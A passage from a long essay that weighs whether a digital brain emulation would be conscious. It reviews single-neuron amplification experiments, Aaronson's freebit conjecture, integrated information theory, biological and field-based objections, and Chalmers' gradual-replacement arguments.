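Much of the evidence for amplification begins with a spike, which is a much larger event than the opening of one ion channel. *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) reports recordings from the whisker area of living rats in which one extra spike in one neuron produced about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to. If each of those had the same effect, there would be 784 more spikes at the next step and almost 22,000 at the one after that, and the rat would soon have a seizure.

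Healthy brains don't produce bursts in which every neuron fires at once, partly because inhibitory neurons hold the others back. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* points out that the low, irregular firing seen in the cortex implies that fluctuations in average activity don't set off such bursts. So total activity can stay fairly steady while an extra spike changes which neurons fire and when.

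Izhikevich and Edelman (2008), in *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, followed these changes across a whole simulated network of one million neurons and almost half a billion synapses. They took its large-scale wiring from scans of a human brain, its local circuits from cats and its neurons' firing patterns from rats. For the first half-hour of simulated time, they added random releases of chemical signals at the synapses, because the network fell silent without them. By the end of that half-hour, the synapses had adjusted enough for the network to stay active by itself, and they switched the noise off.

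They could then run the model twice from exactly the same state, adding one spike in one neuron the second time. The two runs looked alike at first, but on average, after 400 milliseconds, their total electrical activity differed by one standard deviation. Eventually the extra spike altered the activity of every neuron. Removing a spike had the same effect, and the choice of neuron made little difference. The runs diverged faster in larger networks.

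This is well inside Aaronson's ten seconds, but the result comes from a simulation whose neurons had fewer synapses than real ones. The researchers also tested a single extra input to one neuron, which is a smaller change than a spike. It took longer to spread through the network and often had no effect. A molecular event would presumably have no effect even more often. But a real brain contains tens of billions of neurons and an enormous number of molecular events every second, so only a tiny fraction of those events would need to spread.

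Izhikevich and Edelman were unsure whether their result meant that every spike of every neuron helps determine what the brain does next, or that individual spikes are too volatile to matter and scientists should study only statistical patterns of firing. Functionalists would welcome the second reading, while Aaronson needs something closer to the first.

Newer techniques let researchers use light to trigger spikes in a chosen neuron. *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex* describes 16 experiments on six awake mice, in which researchers repeatedly stimulated single neurons in the visual cortex and watched between 100 and 300 of their neighbours. Excitation spread rapidly and widely through the upper layers of the cortex. In rats, according to *Burst spiking of a single cortical neuron modifies global brain state*, repeated bursts from one neuron could switch the cortex between activity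 resembling deep sleep and activity resembling dreaming sleep, with changes detected several millimetres away. Both effects came from repeated stimulation, which disturbs the cortex much more than one accidental spike does.

### From spikes to behaviour

A disturbance could spread through the whole cortex without changing what an animal does. *What do single neurons in the rat's brain contribute to movement* (Brecht, 2006), a conference summary, describes an experiment that tested whether one neuron's firing can affect behaviour. Researchers trained rats to lick through an infrared beam whenever they felt a weak electrical stimulus in the whisker area, then mixed in trials where they made just one neuron fire between 5 and 40 spikes. The rats responded on 25.8 per cent of these trials, compared with 19.9 per cent of trials without stimulation. Passing twice the current just outside the neuron,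 without making it fire, did not affect their behaviour.

Houweling and Brecht (2008), in *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, estimated that stimulating one neuron produced a response in an average of 5 per cent of trials. The effect varied greatly between cells and tended to be stronger for inhibitory neurons than for excitatory ones. The animals' reaction times were long and variable. Brecht also reports that in lightly anaesthetised rats, stimulating a single neuron in the motor cortex was enough to cause long sequences of small whisker movements.

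The timing of spikes matters too. Doron, von Heimendahl and colleagues (2014), in *Spiking Irregularity and Frequency Modulate the Behavioral Report of Single-Neuron Stimulation*, concluded that rats are sensitive to the pattern of one neuron's spikes and combine information over a few hundred milliseconds or more. This is hard to explain if the brain averages by simply adding up spikes. Bernardi and colleagues' simulated network reproduced the main results better when the circuit reading its activity responded to sudden changes in that activity rather than to its total.

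Not every neuron has this influence. When Voigt, Brecht and Houweling (2008) stimulated single cells in the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the whiskers to the cortex, the rats responded no more often than without stimulation. In *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, Borst and Houweling (2018) found that an excitatory neuron's effect on detection was related to how strongly it normally responded to the whiskers. A random molecular event is therefore much more likely to affect behavior in some cells than in others.

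*How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* reports that mice need about 14 active cortical neurons, each firing roughly ten spikes, to detect stimulation reliably. That total of 140 spikes is lower than an earlier estimate of about 300 spikes across 60 neurons. But researchers had trained these mice to notice artificial stimulation and rewarded them for doing so. The experiments show that a brain can learn to use a signal this small, but they don't show that its ordinary choices depend on such small signals.

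The conjecture needs single cells only to tip a few close decisions, not to control behaviour reliably. The experiments make this plausible, but none has followed the whole chain from a molecule to a decision, and the evidence for its links comes from different animals, different disturbances and a computer model. The behavioural results are also changes in probability, measured over many trials. A good probabilistic model could include such changes and still treat the underlying fluctuations as ordinary noise.

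### How much averages out

London and colleagues drew a conclusion from their 28 extra spikes that is much less favorable to the conjecture. They calculated that amplification must make a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, whatever the animal is sensing. They describe this variation as pure noise that carries no information. A brain that computed with precisely timed spikes would have trouble functioning with this noise unless it produced large, sudden jumps in voltage to override it, and the researchers rarely saw such jumps. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on a rate code, in which the number of spikes over some period matters more than the exact timing of each one.

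The best-known way to reduce noise is to combine many neurons. *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks* reports that small groups of neurons in a rat's touch cortex are about seven times better than single neurons at identifying which whisker was moved. If N neurons carry the same signal and each adds independent noise of variance σ², the variance of their average is σ²/N. Averaging over 10,000 neurons would therefore make the standard deviation of the noise 100 times smaller than in a single neuron.

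Unfortunately for the brain, its neurons share inputs and so they share some of their noise. If the noise in every pair of neurons has correlation c, the variance of the average is

σ²[c + (1 − c)/N],

which never falls below cσ², however many neurons you add. With c = 0.1, even a million neurons are only about three times steadier than one. Averaging therefore makes most behaviour dependable without guaranteeing that fluctuations never tip a close decision.

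Some of the apparent noise may also come from our ignorance of what the animal was doing. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, closely tracked mice as they moved their whiskers against objects. More than 70 per cent of the recorded spikes came in brief periods just after a touch. The number of spikes per touch varied less than it would if spikes arrived independently at random, and often as little as is mathematically possible. A neuron can't fire half a spike, so one that averages 1.5 spikes per touch has to fire sometimes once and sometimes twice. In this layer of the cortex, during this task, there was sometimes almost no variation beyond that minimum, which leaves much less to attribute to amplified molecular noise, at least at an early stage of processing touch.

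Models that ignore molecules have also had some success. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, who led the work on extra spikes, trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex. Given the timing of the neuron's incoming signals, a network with five to eight layers could predict its spikes to the millisecond. This suggests that a neuron is far more complicated than a simple switch, but that a program could still replace it without modeling its chemistry. Because the networks imitated a simulation rather than a living cell, the results don't show how well a network could predict the effects of real molecular noise.

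Models based on wiring diagrams provide similar evidence for whole brains. If a fly's simple behaviours depended on the fate of every molecule, a model as crude as the one Eon Systems built on should fail completely, and it doesn't. But we should expect a feeding reflex shared by all flies to survive averaging. The conjecture is about what one particular animal will do when it could easily do either of two things, and nobody has shown that a wiring diagram can predict that.

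Neuroscientists are divided. In 2025, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published a survey of 312 of them. About 70 per cent agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses. When asked how likely it was that someone could in theory create an emulation from the structure of a preserved brain, respondents gave a median answer of about 40 per cent. This is considerably more doubt than you might expect from reading Sandberg and Bostrom, who adopt scale separation as a working assumption in their roadmap. But someone can doubt that a preserved brain retains enough structure without thinking that an emulation would need its quantum states.

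Aaronson's abstraction layer is something an outsider could read without destroying the brain, so an emulation made by slicing up a dead, preserved brain wouldn't strictly prove that such a layer exists. It would still count against the conjecture. If the emulation captured everything except ordinary noise, the relevant information must have been in large-scale structure, and no known law of physics stops someone from reading that structure without destroying the brain.

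### Whether evolution keeps its levels apart

Engineers separate levels of abstraction to make programming easier. Natural selection doesn't favor brains for being easy to program, and it can exploit any useful physical effect at any scale. In the LessWrong post *Is the mind a program?*, EuanMcLean (2024) therefore expects evolution to have produced a web of dependencies between levels.

EuanMcLean disputes the claim that a simulation at some coarse level of detail, running at normal speed on a computer small enough to fit on the Earth, would have the same conscious experience as the brain it simulates. He gives the example of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. How it spreads depends on electromagnetic fields, ion channels and thermal fluctuations. A model that leaves these out doesn't account for everything that affects the neurons, but including them brings in further details,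 and the model keeps growing. He accepts that the case for any single mechanism is tenuous, but thinks there are so many candidates that at least one of them probably matters.

Seth Herd, who says he has spent 23 years in computational neuroscience, was unpersuaded. He had considered many such mechanisms and still believed that signaling between neurons is what matters. He thought most of the brain's remaining complexity exists to keep those signals flowing, and that a computer could simulate its effects with fairly little computation. If consciousness depended on all the fine detail, he argued, the brain would be very unreliable, and people would lose consciousness whenever they entered a magnetic field or their electrolytes went slightly out of balance.

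The brain's tolerance of physical disturbance is a strong reply to the objection that evolution had no reason to make brains easy to simulate. People stay awake and able to talk inside MRI scanners, and they think tolerably well through mild fevers and after several cups of coffee. Severe electrolyte problems can cause a coma, but ordinary variation doesn't. Natural selection favors animals that keep working when the temperature changes, and that creates some separation between levels.

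Another commenter, Rafael Harth, said EuanMcLean would need to show that a molecular process plays a major part in the computation and that a bit of extra code couldn't replace it. He thought showing that the process affects neurons wasn't enough, because leaving it out of a simulation might only remove a source of error. Charlie Steiner observed that complete separation is too much to ask of any interesting system. For example, his own laptop had a wiring fault that affected what it did, although nobody would include the fault in an abstract description of a laptop.

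EuanMcLean agreed that separation comes in degrees and said that brains have less of it than people tend to assume. That seems a reasonable guess, but it isn't enough to support the conjecture. A system with little separation may take a great deal of computation to simulate even if an outsider with enough time could read all the information in it. Aaronson's argument needs the lack of separation to extend down to quantum states that nobody can copy.

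### Whether other noise would do

Even if molecular fluctuations sometimes change what people decide, it is unclear whether those fluctuations are quantum or merely thermal, the ordinary jostling of warm molecules. Aaronson quotes two neuroscientists whom the philosopher Mark Balaguer consulted. Christof Koch answered that nobody yet knows how much of the randomness in neurons comes from magnified quantum fluctuations and how much from classical physics. Sebastian Seung thought this was more a question for physicists. A third neuroscientist, Haim Sompolinsky, doubts that such fluctuations have any role in thinking, but he concluded that present knowledge can't rule out that quantum mechanics leaves the brain's choices partly undetermined.

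The boundary between thermal and quantum noise isn't sharp. Molecules in a liquid collide constantly, and each collision magnifies small differences in their paths. Tracing a thermal jolt backwards would soon require knowing positions and speeds more precisely than quantum mechanics allows. So thermal noise may well have quantum origins. That isn't enough for Aaronson's argument, though, because it requires freebits rather than ordinary quantum noise.

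Steven Byrnes, a commenter on EuanMcLean's post, gave an example that shows a functionalist can accept that tiny physical differences change what a person thinks. While Byrnes works in his flat, the building manager tosses a coin and sets the basement thermostat to either 20 or 20.1 degrees. The difference in temperature alters the release of chemicals at a few synapses, and in time Byrnes has a completely different train of thought, perhaps having a good idea in one case and missing it in the other. Byrnes accepts that the difference is amplified in this way, and insists that it is his mind and his consciousness either way.

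He thinks a functionalist would treat a simulation the same way. If someone started five copies of his brain's program, each with its own stream of random numbers, their thoughts would gradually diverge, but all five would be conscious. Harth made the related point that a practical simulation could include noise similar to the brain's own. An emulation would then be unpredictable in much the same way as the original, though it wouldn't make the same decisions at the same moments.

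A little evidence suggests that artificial noise can substitute for natural noise. In their brain simulation, Izhikevich and Edelman used computer-generated random events in place of the spontaneous chemical releases that occur at real synapses. These events kept the simulated network active, and it produced rhythms and travelling waves similar to those recorded from animals. The simulation didn't test for consciousness, but it shows that artificial noise can do at least one job that natural noise is thought to do.

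A more direct experiment would replace the natural noise in part of a living brain with an artificial imitation and look for changes in behaviour. It's hard to see what result could support Aaronson's conjecture. The animal would make some different choices, as Byrnes did when the thermostat changed, but an experimenter could compare only the pattern over many trials. If that pattern shifted, a functionalist would say that the imitation wasn't good enough, and if it didn't, a defender of the conjecture could say that whatever the imitation lacks never shows up in averages.

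In Aaronson's view, the organisation of the brain, not the noise, explains memory, character and skill. He says he would no more call freebits a person's true essence than he would the myelin that insulates nerve fibres. The freebits only prevent an outsider from giving reliable odds for what the brain will do. He admits that this is a strange claim, though he sees no logical flaw in it. But if the noise contributes nothing to the organisation of a mind, replacing it with similar noise should leave that organisation unchanged, so a substitute seems adequate.

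### What would refute the conjecture

Aaronson says the decisive result would be building a machine that could copy all the information in a brain that affects behaviour, without harming the person. Given what the person later saw and heard, the machine would predict the probabilities of their choices, though not necessarily each choice, as well as physicists predict the probability that a radioactive atom will decay.

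To refute the conjecture, the machine would have to show that its probabilities could not be improved. Suppose someone turns left at a certain junction on half of their walks. A predictor who says "50 per cent" every morning will have an excellent record without knowing anything about the person's brain, but a better predictor might have noticed that they turn left whenever they are hungry. Aaronson suggests that the machine could rule out such improvements by giving a complete quantum-mechanical account of where its probabilities come from.

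Less spectacular discoveries could also refute the freebit picture. Neuroscientists might find that quantum events take so long to affect neural firing that they have no sensible connection with any decision, or that the events leave readable traces elsewhere. Physicists might show that every particle able to affect a decision came from some large-scale source, such as the sun, that somebody could have measured beforehand. Or they might find a simple description of the early universe's quantum state, which would leave no room for freebits unless some uncertainty remained about our own place in the universe.

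If a machine predicted people accurately for ten seconds, a determined defender of freebits could say that they noticeably affect behavior only after a minute, and later that they do so only after an hour. Aaronson compares this to supersymmetry, a theory in physics whose supporters can always hope that the particles it predicts will turn up at the next higher energy. He calls both ideas "falsifiable in degrees", because each retreat leaves the theory explaining less of what it was invented to explain. He could imagine researchers in neuroscience, molecular biology and physics knowing more about these questions in fifty years.

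JBlack, another reader of EuanMcLean's post, pointed out that failing to make a perfect replica of one particular brain is very different from failing to make any conscious emulation. A machine that fell short of Aaronson's standard might still produce somebody with your memories, temperament and sense of humour who sometimes made different choices than you would have.

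## Other physical features a simulation might lack

If neuroscientists discovered that brains have a clean digital abstraction layer, Aaronson's conjecture would fail, but several other critics of brain emulation could keep their objections. They also think that running the right program isn't enough for consciousness, but the features they think are missing have little to do with whether anyone can copy or predict the system.

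### Integrated information

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first set out in 2004, is the most precise of these views. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) take every experience to have five features: it exists for the person who has it, it has parts, it is one specific experience out of many possible ones, it is unified, and it has definite limits. Unity means, for example, that when you see the word "honeymoon", you don't have separate experiences of "honey" and "moon". They argue from these features that a conscious system must have physical features to match. Above all, its parts must affect one another in a way that can't be reduced to separate groups acting alone.

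Two pairs of logic gates, each gate either on or off, illustrate the idea. In the first pair, each gate copies the other's state at every step. In the second, each gate copies its own. If we cut the connections between the gates in each pair and replace each lost input with a coin toss, the second pair behaves as before. In the first pair, the present state determined the next state with certainty before the cut, but afterwards that next state has a probability of only 1/4.

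The theory's measure, Φ (phi), is far more elaborate, but it relies on the same sort of comparison, using the cut that makes the least difference. If some cut makes no difference, Φ is zero and the system as a whole has no experience. A group of parts is conscious only if its Φ is higher than that of any overlapping group. Tononi and Koch call such a group a complex.

The theory does explain some puzzling facts about brains. The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose most of it to a stroke become clumsy and slur their speech without reporting any loss of consciousness. Tononi and Koch point out that the cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, so its Φ should be low. They also cite experiments in which researchers send a magnetic pulse through the skull and record the brain's electrical response. In a conscious person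 the response is widespread and varied. In deep sleep or under general anaesthesia it stays local or spreads in a simple, uniform pattern. By 2014, an index of the response's complexity had dropped with loss of consciousness in everyone tested.

This is good evidence that something like integration accompanies consciousness in brains. But sleep and anaesthesia also change what the brain computes, so a functionalist would expect much the same results.

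The two views disagree about computers. Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend space-time around the machine that runs it. The analogy doesn't settle much, because a simulated calculator really does add, and the dispute is over whether consciousness is more like mass or addition. Their stronger argument is that the computer is itself a physical object, so the theory has to assess its transistors and wires, and each transistor connects to only a few others. In 2014 they suspected that such a machine would break up into many tiny complexes, each with a very low Φ and running at the speed of the computer's clock. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2025 classification of objections to conscious machines, makes the same point more generally, that causal power in this sense depends on the physical connections, whatever virtual system runs on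 them.

### Four gates and a computer

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, addressed that suspicion with a calculation. They took pairs of systems made of simple on-off units. In each pair, one system was a basic stored-program computer that simulated the other. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes an example in which a computer with 117 logic gates simulates a network of four, called PQRS. The two are functionally equivalent.

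PQRS forms a single complex, with a rich structure of causes and effects among its gates. The computer as a whole has an integration of exactly zero. Some of its components, such as the clock and the memory registers, form small complexes, which would be the same if you loaded the computer with a description of some other network. Findlay and colleagues conclude that two systems can be functionally equivalent without having the same experience, whatever the simulated system does. They think a computer might simulate every neuron in your brain without having your experience.

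The problem also arises outside computers. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three tiny systems that all count coins and go through equivalent overall sequences of states, but have different causal structures because they are wired differently. Two of them form three-unit complexes that are equally hard to divide, but one has a much simpler internal structure and so, according to the theory, much less experience.

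These results are evidence about consciousness only to the extent that integrated information theory is credible. They show that the theory's conclusion about digital emulations follows from its mathematics, not just from a hunch about silicon. Someone who doubts that Φ measures consciousness can accept every figure and still think that the 117 gates and the four gates don't differ in experience, presumably because neither has any.

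### Zombies and grids

The theory's treatment of loops causes it more trouble. In a feed-forward network, signals travel in only one direction, so Φ is zero. But for any network with loops, there is a feed-forward network, usually much larger, that gives approximately the same outputs for the same inputs over a limited number of steps. Tononi and Koch accept that a feed-forward replica of you could therefore be a "perfect" zombie, able to discuss your childhood and complain about your toothache while feeling nothing.

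If so, it's hard to see how an experiment could confirm the theory, since researchers ultimately rely on what their subjects say and do. Hanson and Walker (2019) start from the principle that any scientific theory must have testable consequences. In *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, they make the problem harder by describing feed-forward systems whose internal states also correspond one-to-one with those of the original.

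Tononi and Koch reply that scientists often test a theory where conditions are good and then extrapolate. Physicists derived black holes from general relativity long before anyone observed one. Similarly, researchers can test their theory on healthy people who fall asleep and wake up, and then apply it to infants, octopuses and machines. That method is reasonable, but in healthy people function and causal structure change together. An emulation would preserve the brain's function without its causal structure, so the theory's conclusion about emulations depends mostly on extrapolation.

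*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) argues mainly against the claim that a simulated brain would not be conscious, partly by appealing to self-knowledge. An emulation would insist that it was conscious, and the simulated events that led it to do so would match those in the original brain. If those events produce a false belief in the emulation, it's unclear why the same events would give the original brain knowledge that it is conscious.

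*Only what exists can cause* offers a possible answer, which is that only a conscious entity properly exists and so only a conscious entity can properly cause anything. When you say that you are in pain, your experience causes the words, whereas the emulation's words come from many separate events in its transistors, "dust causing dust". This distinguishes the two cases only for someone who already accepts the theory's unusual account of existence. The distinction also wouldn't help a worried emulation find out which case it was in.

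Aaronson objects in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that, according to the theory, a simple two-dimensional grid of logic gates would be conscious, although the same gates in a single line would not. Tononi accepted this. Aaronson admired his honesty, but suggested that such a consequence should make people re-examine their reasons for believing the theory. This seems right, because the experiments with magnetic pulses give us some reason to think that integration matters in brains, but not nearly enough to conclude that an idle grid is conscious.

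### Integration without amplification

Both Tononi's theory and the amplification requirement would deny consciousness to an emulation on a laptop, but they disagree about almost everything else. According to *Only what exists can cause*, a computer that simulates your neurons should one day be able to predict your choices almost perfectly over a few seconds, perhaps before you have made them. This would be eerie, but it would not threaten your consciousness or even your free will.

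The reason is that predicting an event differs from causing it. If two identical rows of dominoes start to fall at the same moment, each falling domino in the first row lets you predict what happens next in both rows, but it causes only its neighbour to fall. A computer that predicts your decisions is like the second row, because its activity matches your brain's but doesn't cause your decisions.

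The theory does require some randomness, because its smallest units must always have more than one possible next state, whatever their inputs. But the randomness doesn't have to grow into anything visible, and *Only what exists can cause* says quantum events are unlikely to affect a decision within a few seconds. Tononi and Koch think human consciousness probably depends on neurons over about 100 milliseconds, rather than on molecules over billionths of a second.

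The views differ on two imaginary machines. The first is a neuromorphic chip, which has a physical component for each neuron and a physical connection for each synapse, and its factory can make a thousand identical chips. Tononi and Koch see no reason why hardware of this kind couldn't one day approach our level of consciousness, but Aaronson's conjecture excludes the chip because it can be copied. The second machine is a conventional processor, with a memory and a clock, built from components that amplify molecular fluctuations in a way nobody can copy. It might satisfy Aaronson's requirement, but under Tononi and Koch's theory it would probably still break up into tiny complexes.

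The first machine also shows that integrated information theory doesn't remove the puzzles that led Aaronson to his conjecture. A thousand identical conscious chips would still raise questions about which copy you should expect to be.

### Living matter

Searle's objection to emulation is broader than Tononi and Koch's, because it also applies to a machine with a separate physical part for each neuron, which could satisfy their theory. *Against Neural Chauvinism* (Cuda, 1985) quotes Searle as saying that a machine in which non-biological parts take over the role of every neuron is "simulating the wrong things about the brain". In Searle's view, the machine reproduces the formal pattern of neural firing but not the brain's causal properties, by which he means its ability to produce mental states that are about something, such as a belief about the weather.

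Aaronson asks what magic carbon-based biology has that nobody could ever replicate in silicon. Searle can fairly answer that he never claimed it had any. He allows that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain would think, and he leaves it to science to find out what those powers are. But his answer doesn't help us tell whether a particular machine has them.

Aaronson admits that someone could put the same challenge to any view, including his own, by asking why amplified fluctuations should bring about experience any more than carbon does. He says his conjecture is meant only to draw a defensible line between conscious systems and others, not to explain consciousness, and that we should judge every such line by how well it classifies hard cases. Searle's view does badly by that standard because it draws no line until somebody identifies the causal powers it says consciousness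 requires.

Another feature a simulation might lack is life, which the neuroscientist Anil Seth ties to consciousness in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* describes biological naturalism as the claim that consciousness needs an organic, living substrate, and adds that the view has many versions. On this view, an emulation could include equations for the brain's supply of oxygen and sugar, but it would have no metabolism of its own and nothing to keep alive.

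A critic can reply that life may just be how evolution produced conscious systems. All known flying animals are alive, but aeroplanes fly without being alive. Patients in intensive care can also stay conscious while machines take over their breathing and filter their blood. Seth's defenders could answer that the patients' cells are still keeping themselves alive. That is true, but it makes the defenders' view hard to test, because no experimenter can remove metabolism from a neuron and leave its signals intact. Until someone finds an effect of metabolism on experience that doesn't work through those signals, the case that consciousness depends on life rests mainly on the fact that every conscious creature we know of is alive.

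Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024), in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, take a more moderate position. They rule out replicating human consciousness with present AI, but not artificial forms of consciousness that differ profoundly from ours. They compare the problem to making life in a test tube. Biologists know all the molecular components of the simplest organisms, but nobody has yet assembled them into a living one. Much of their evidence concerns what ordinary artificial neural networks leave out, such as the effects of dopamine and the separate sets of inputs that some cortical neurons have. A brain emulation would presumably include these features, so this evidence counts more against today's AI than against emulation.

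### Computation that belongs to its hardware

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru defend a view they call biological computationalism. They accept that the brain computes, but deny that its computation is a program that could run on another machine. They argue that a brain's computation is inseparable from the material that performs it, and that what happens at one scale is inseparable from what happens at the others.

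If they are right, the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom assume doesn't exist. This resembles Aaronson's inseparability condition, but it doesn't require freebits or uncopyable quantum states. Like EuanMcLean's argument, it shows at most that simulating a brain would take a lot of computation. A defender must argue separately that even a perfect digital simulation would be the wrong kind of process.

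*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) supplies a formal one. The phrase "mortal computation" comes from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who used it for a computation so closely bound to its hardware that it dies when the hardware does. The argument grants the functionalist that consciousness consists in carrying out some computation, c*, and then runs as follows:

1. Any system that runs programs, from a phone to a supercomputer, must carry out an instruction set, the list of basic operations on which its programs rely.
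2. At least one conscious animal can't do this. A mouse, say, can't follow the logical steps that an instruction set requires.
3. The mouse is conscious, so it must carry out c*.
4. If c* were a program, the mouse would have to carry out an instruction set, and it can't. So c* isn't a program.

The choice of animal matters, because a person with a pencil and enough patience can follow an instruction set.

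A functionalist should question how the argument defines a program. An abacus and a pocket calculator can both add 17 and 25, although only the calculator has an instruction set. Most people would say that they perform the same addition by different means. Likewise, a mouse might carry out the same computation c* as a computer without running a program. The proof rules this out only by treating the instruction set as part of the computation. That choice is defensible, but functionalists don't have to accept it.

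### Electromagnetic fields

Some critics think that information is too abstract to be an experience. *Problems with theories that equate consciousness with information or information processing* criticizes Tononi for first claiming only that consciousness "corresponds to" the capacity to integrate information, and later claiming that it is integrated information. Anyone who doubts that step may prefer to identify consciousness with something more tangible.

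A simulation might lack the brain's electromagnetic field. Active neurons create electric and magnetic fields, which doctors can detect with electrodes on the scalp. Johnjoe McFadden and Susan Pockett have each proposed that conscious experience is identical with certain patterns in this field. A field seems well suited to explain the unity of experience because it spreads continuously through the brain, whereas neurons are separate cells.

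An emulation could calculate the field and include its influence on the simulated neurons, so its behaviour need not be less accurate. But the calculation would only produce numbers that describe a field. The pattern of the computer's own physical field would reflect the layout of its circuits rather than the simulated person's thoughts.

One objection to field theories of consciousness is that people remain conscious inside MRI scanners, whose magnetic fields are far stronger than the brain's. A field theorist can reply that a steady external field doesn't erase the changing pattern that the neurons produce. Rapidly changing magnetic pulses do alter experience, but they also make neurons fire, so a functionalist can explain the result equally well. To separate the two views, an experimenter would have to change the field while keeping every neuron's activity the same, then ask the subject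 whether anything felt different. But the answer would depend on neurons whose activity hadn't changed, so the subject couldn't report a difference unless the field had some influence on those neurons.

### Symbols and interpreters

Lerchner (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that computation cannot produce experience. He holds that symbols don't occur in physics. The voltage on a wire can take any value within a range, and it counts as a 1 or a 0 only because somebody has divided the range into two parts and given each a meaning. He calls this "alphabetizing" the physics, and thinks that only an agent who already has experiences can do it. He concludes that computation depends on experience and so cannot create it.

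An ordinary logic circuit gives him some support. Some gates output a high voltage only when both inputs are high. Such a gate is an AND gate if high means 1, but the same gate is an OR gate if high means 0. Nothing in the circuit determines which description is correct.

But under either description, the same inputs cause the same outputs, whether or not anyone is interpreting them. An autopilot, for example, keeps an aircraft level whichever voltage people take to mean 1. A functionalist can identify consciousness with this pattern of causes and effects, which stays the same however you relabel the states. The formal definition of an emulation already allows for such relabelling. *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*, a reply to Lerchner on LessWrong, praises some of his concepts but argues that it is absurd to suppose conscious machines are impossible, on the grounds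 that there is nothing magical about biological brains.

Lerchner says that his argument doesn't depend on biology, and that if an artificial system were ever conscious, it would be because of its physical constitution. This is close to Searle's view. If Lerchner is right, the program doesn't matter, but we still need to know which physical constitutions can produce consciousness. A chip that amplified molecular fluctuations would have a different physical constitution from one that suppressed them, but his argument doesn't imply that this difference would make it more likely to be conscious.

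The table compares these views with Aaronson's. A noisy analogue machine here means one whose continuously varying parts respond to microscopic fluctuations.

| View | What a digital emulation lacks | Could a neuromorphic or noisy analogue machine supply it? | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | Hardware whose parts form one large, highly integrated complex | A neuromorphic machine could, with suitable wiring. Noise alone would not be enough. | People staying fully conscious while integration in their brains collapses |
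| Searle's causal powers | Whatever enables brains to produce mental states | Nobody can tell until someone identifies the powers | A convincing explanation of mental states in terms of computation alone |
| Biological naturalism | A living substrate | Only if the machine were also alive in the relevant sense | Evidence that metabolism matters only because it keeps neural signals going |
| Biological computationalism | Computation inseparable from its material and its scales | Possibly, if the machine's own physics did the computing | A coarse model that reproduces everything relevant about a particular brain |
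| Electromagnetic field theories | The right pattern in a real field | Only if its circuits produced a similar field | Experience staying the same when the field changes and neural activity doesn't |
| Lerchner's abstraction fallacy | The right physical constitution | Possibly, but he doesn't specify the constitution required | An account of computation that needs no interpreter |
| Amplification requirement | Uncopyable fluctuations, amplified as an inseparable part of its operation | A noisy analogue machine might. A neuromorphic chip that anyone could copy would not. | A machine that copies a living brain harmlessly and predicts its choices as well as physics allows |

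## The case that a digital copy would be conscious

Functionalists use a single argument against the many objections that a computer lacks something consciousness requires, such as a metabolism or the right kind of electromagnetic field. They imagine changing the material of a conscious person's brain a little at a time, and ask critics of brain emulation at what point the experience would disappear.

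### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Chalmers (1995) gives the best-known version of this argument in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He defends a principle of organizational invariance: if a system is conscious, any system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has exactly the same kind of experience. The functional organisation of a brain is the pattern of causes and effects connecting its inputs, internal states and outputs. He thinks a law of nature ties experience to this pattern, but he doesn't claim that experience is nothing more than the pattern.

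"Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of a tomato. The fading qualia argument tries to show that a silicon copy of you couldn't lack them:

1. Surgeons could replace your neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. Your behaviour would stay the same throughout.
2. Suppose the silicon brain at the end has no experience. Then your experience either stopped all at once or faded along the way.
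3. It didn't stop all at once, because a single neuron would then have made the difference between a full mental life and nothing.
4. It didn't fade, because halfway through you would have been looking at a tomato, seeing a washed-out pink and sincerely insisting that you saw bright red.
5. So the silicon brain is conscious.

The third step looks safe because people lose neurons all the time without noticing. Losing one cell might occasionally set off a larger change, but here a chip performs the missing cell's function.

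The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. People can be wrong about their own experience. Some patients who go blind after a stroke insist that they can still see, a condition called Anton's syndrome. But they also walk into furniture and make up excuses for it. The half-silicon person reasons and remembers as well as ever, so no fault in their thinking would explain the mistake about the tomato.

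The dancing qualia argument addresses the worry that the silicon brain might have experiences unlike yours, such as seeing blue where you see red. Suppose two stages of the replacement differ in only a small part of the brain, but by enough to change the colour you see. A surgeon installs the chip version of that part beside the original, with a switch between them. Each flip of the switch changes your experience between red and blue. Yet both versions do the same job, so you never remark on the change. Chalmers finds it very implausible that your experience could dance back and forth without your noticing.

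Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, in *Let's Dance!*, object that this argument equivocates. Whether or not they are right, the argument depends on what "notice" means. If noticing a change means becoming disposed to say that something changed, the set-up guarantees that you won't notice, because what you are disposed to say depends on the organisation. Chalmers must also claim that such a large change in experience would have to affect what you say, and someone who thinks experience depends on the brain's material can deny that.

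The fading argument has the same weakness. A critic who dismisses the final robot's claim to be conscious has no obvious reason to trust the half-silicon person, whose testimony comes from the same sort of mechanism. But a critic who distrusts both has to accept that someone could think clearly, attend closely to a pain and still be wrong about how much it hurts.

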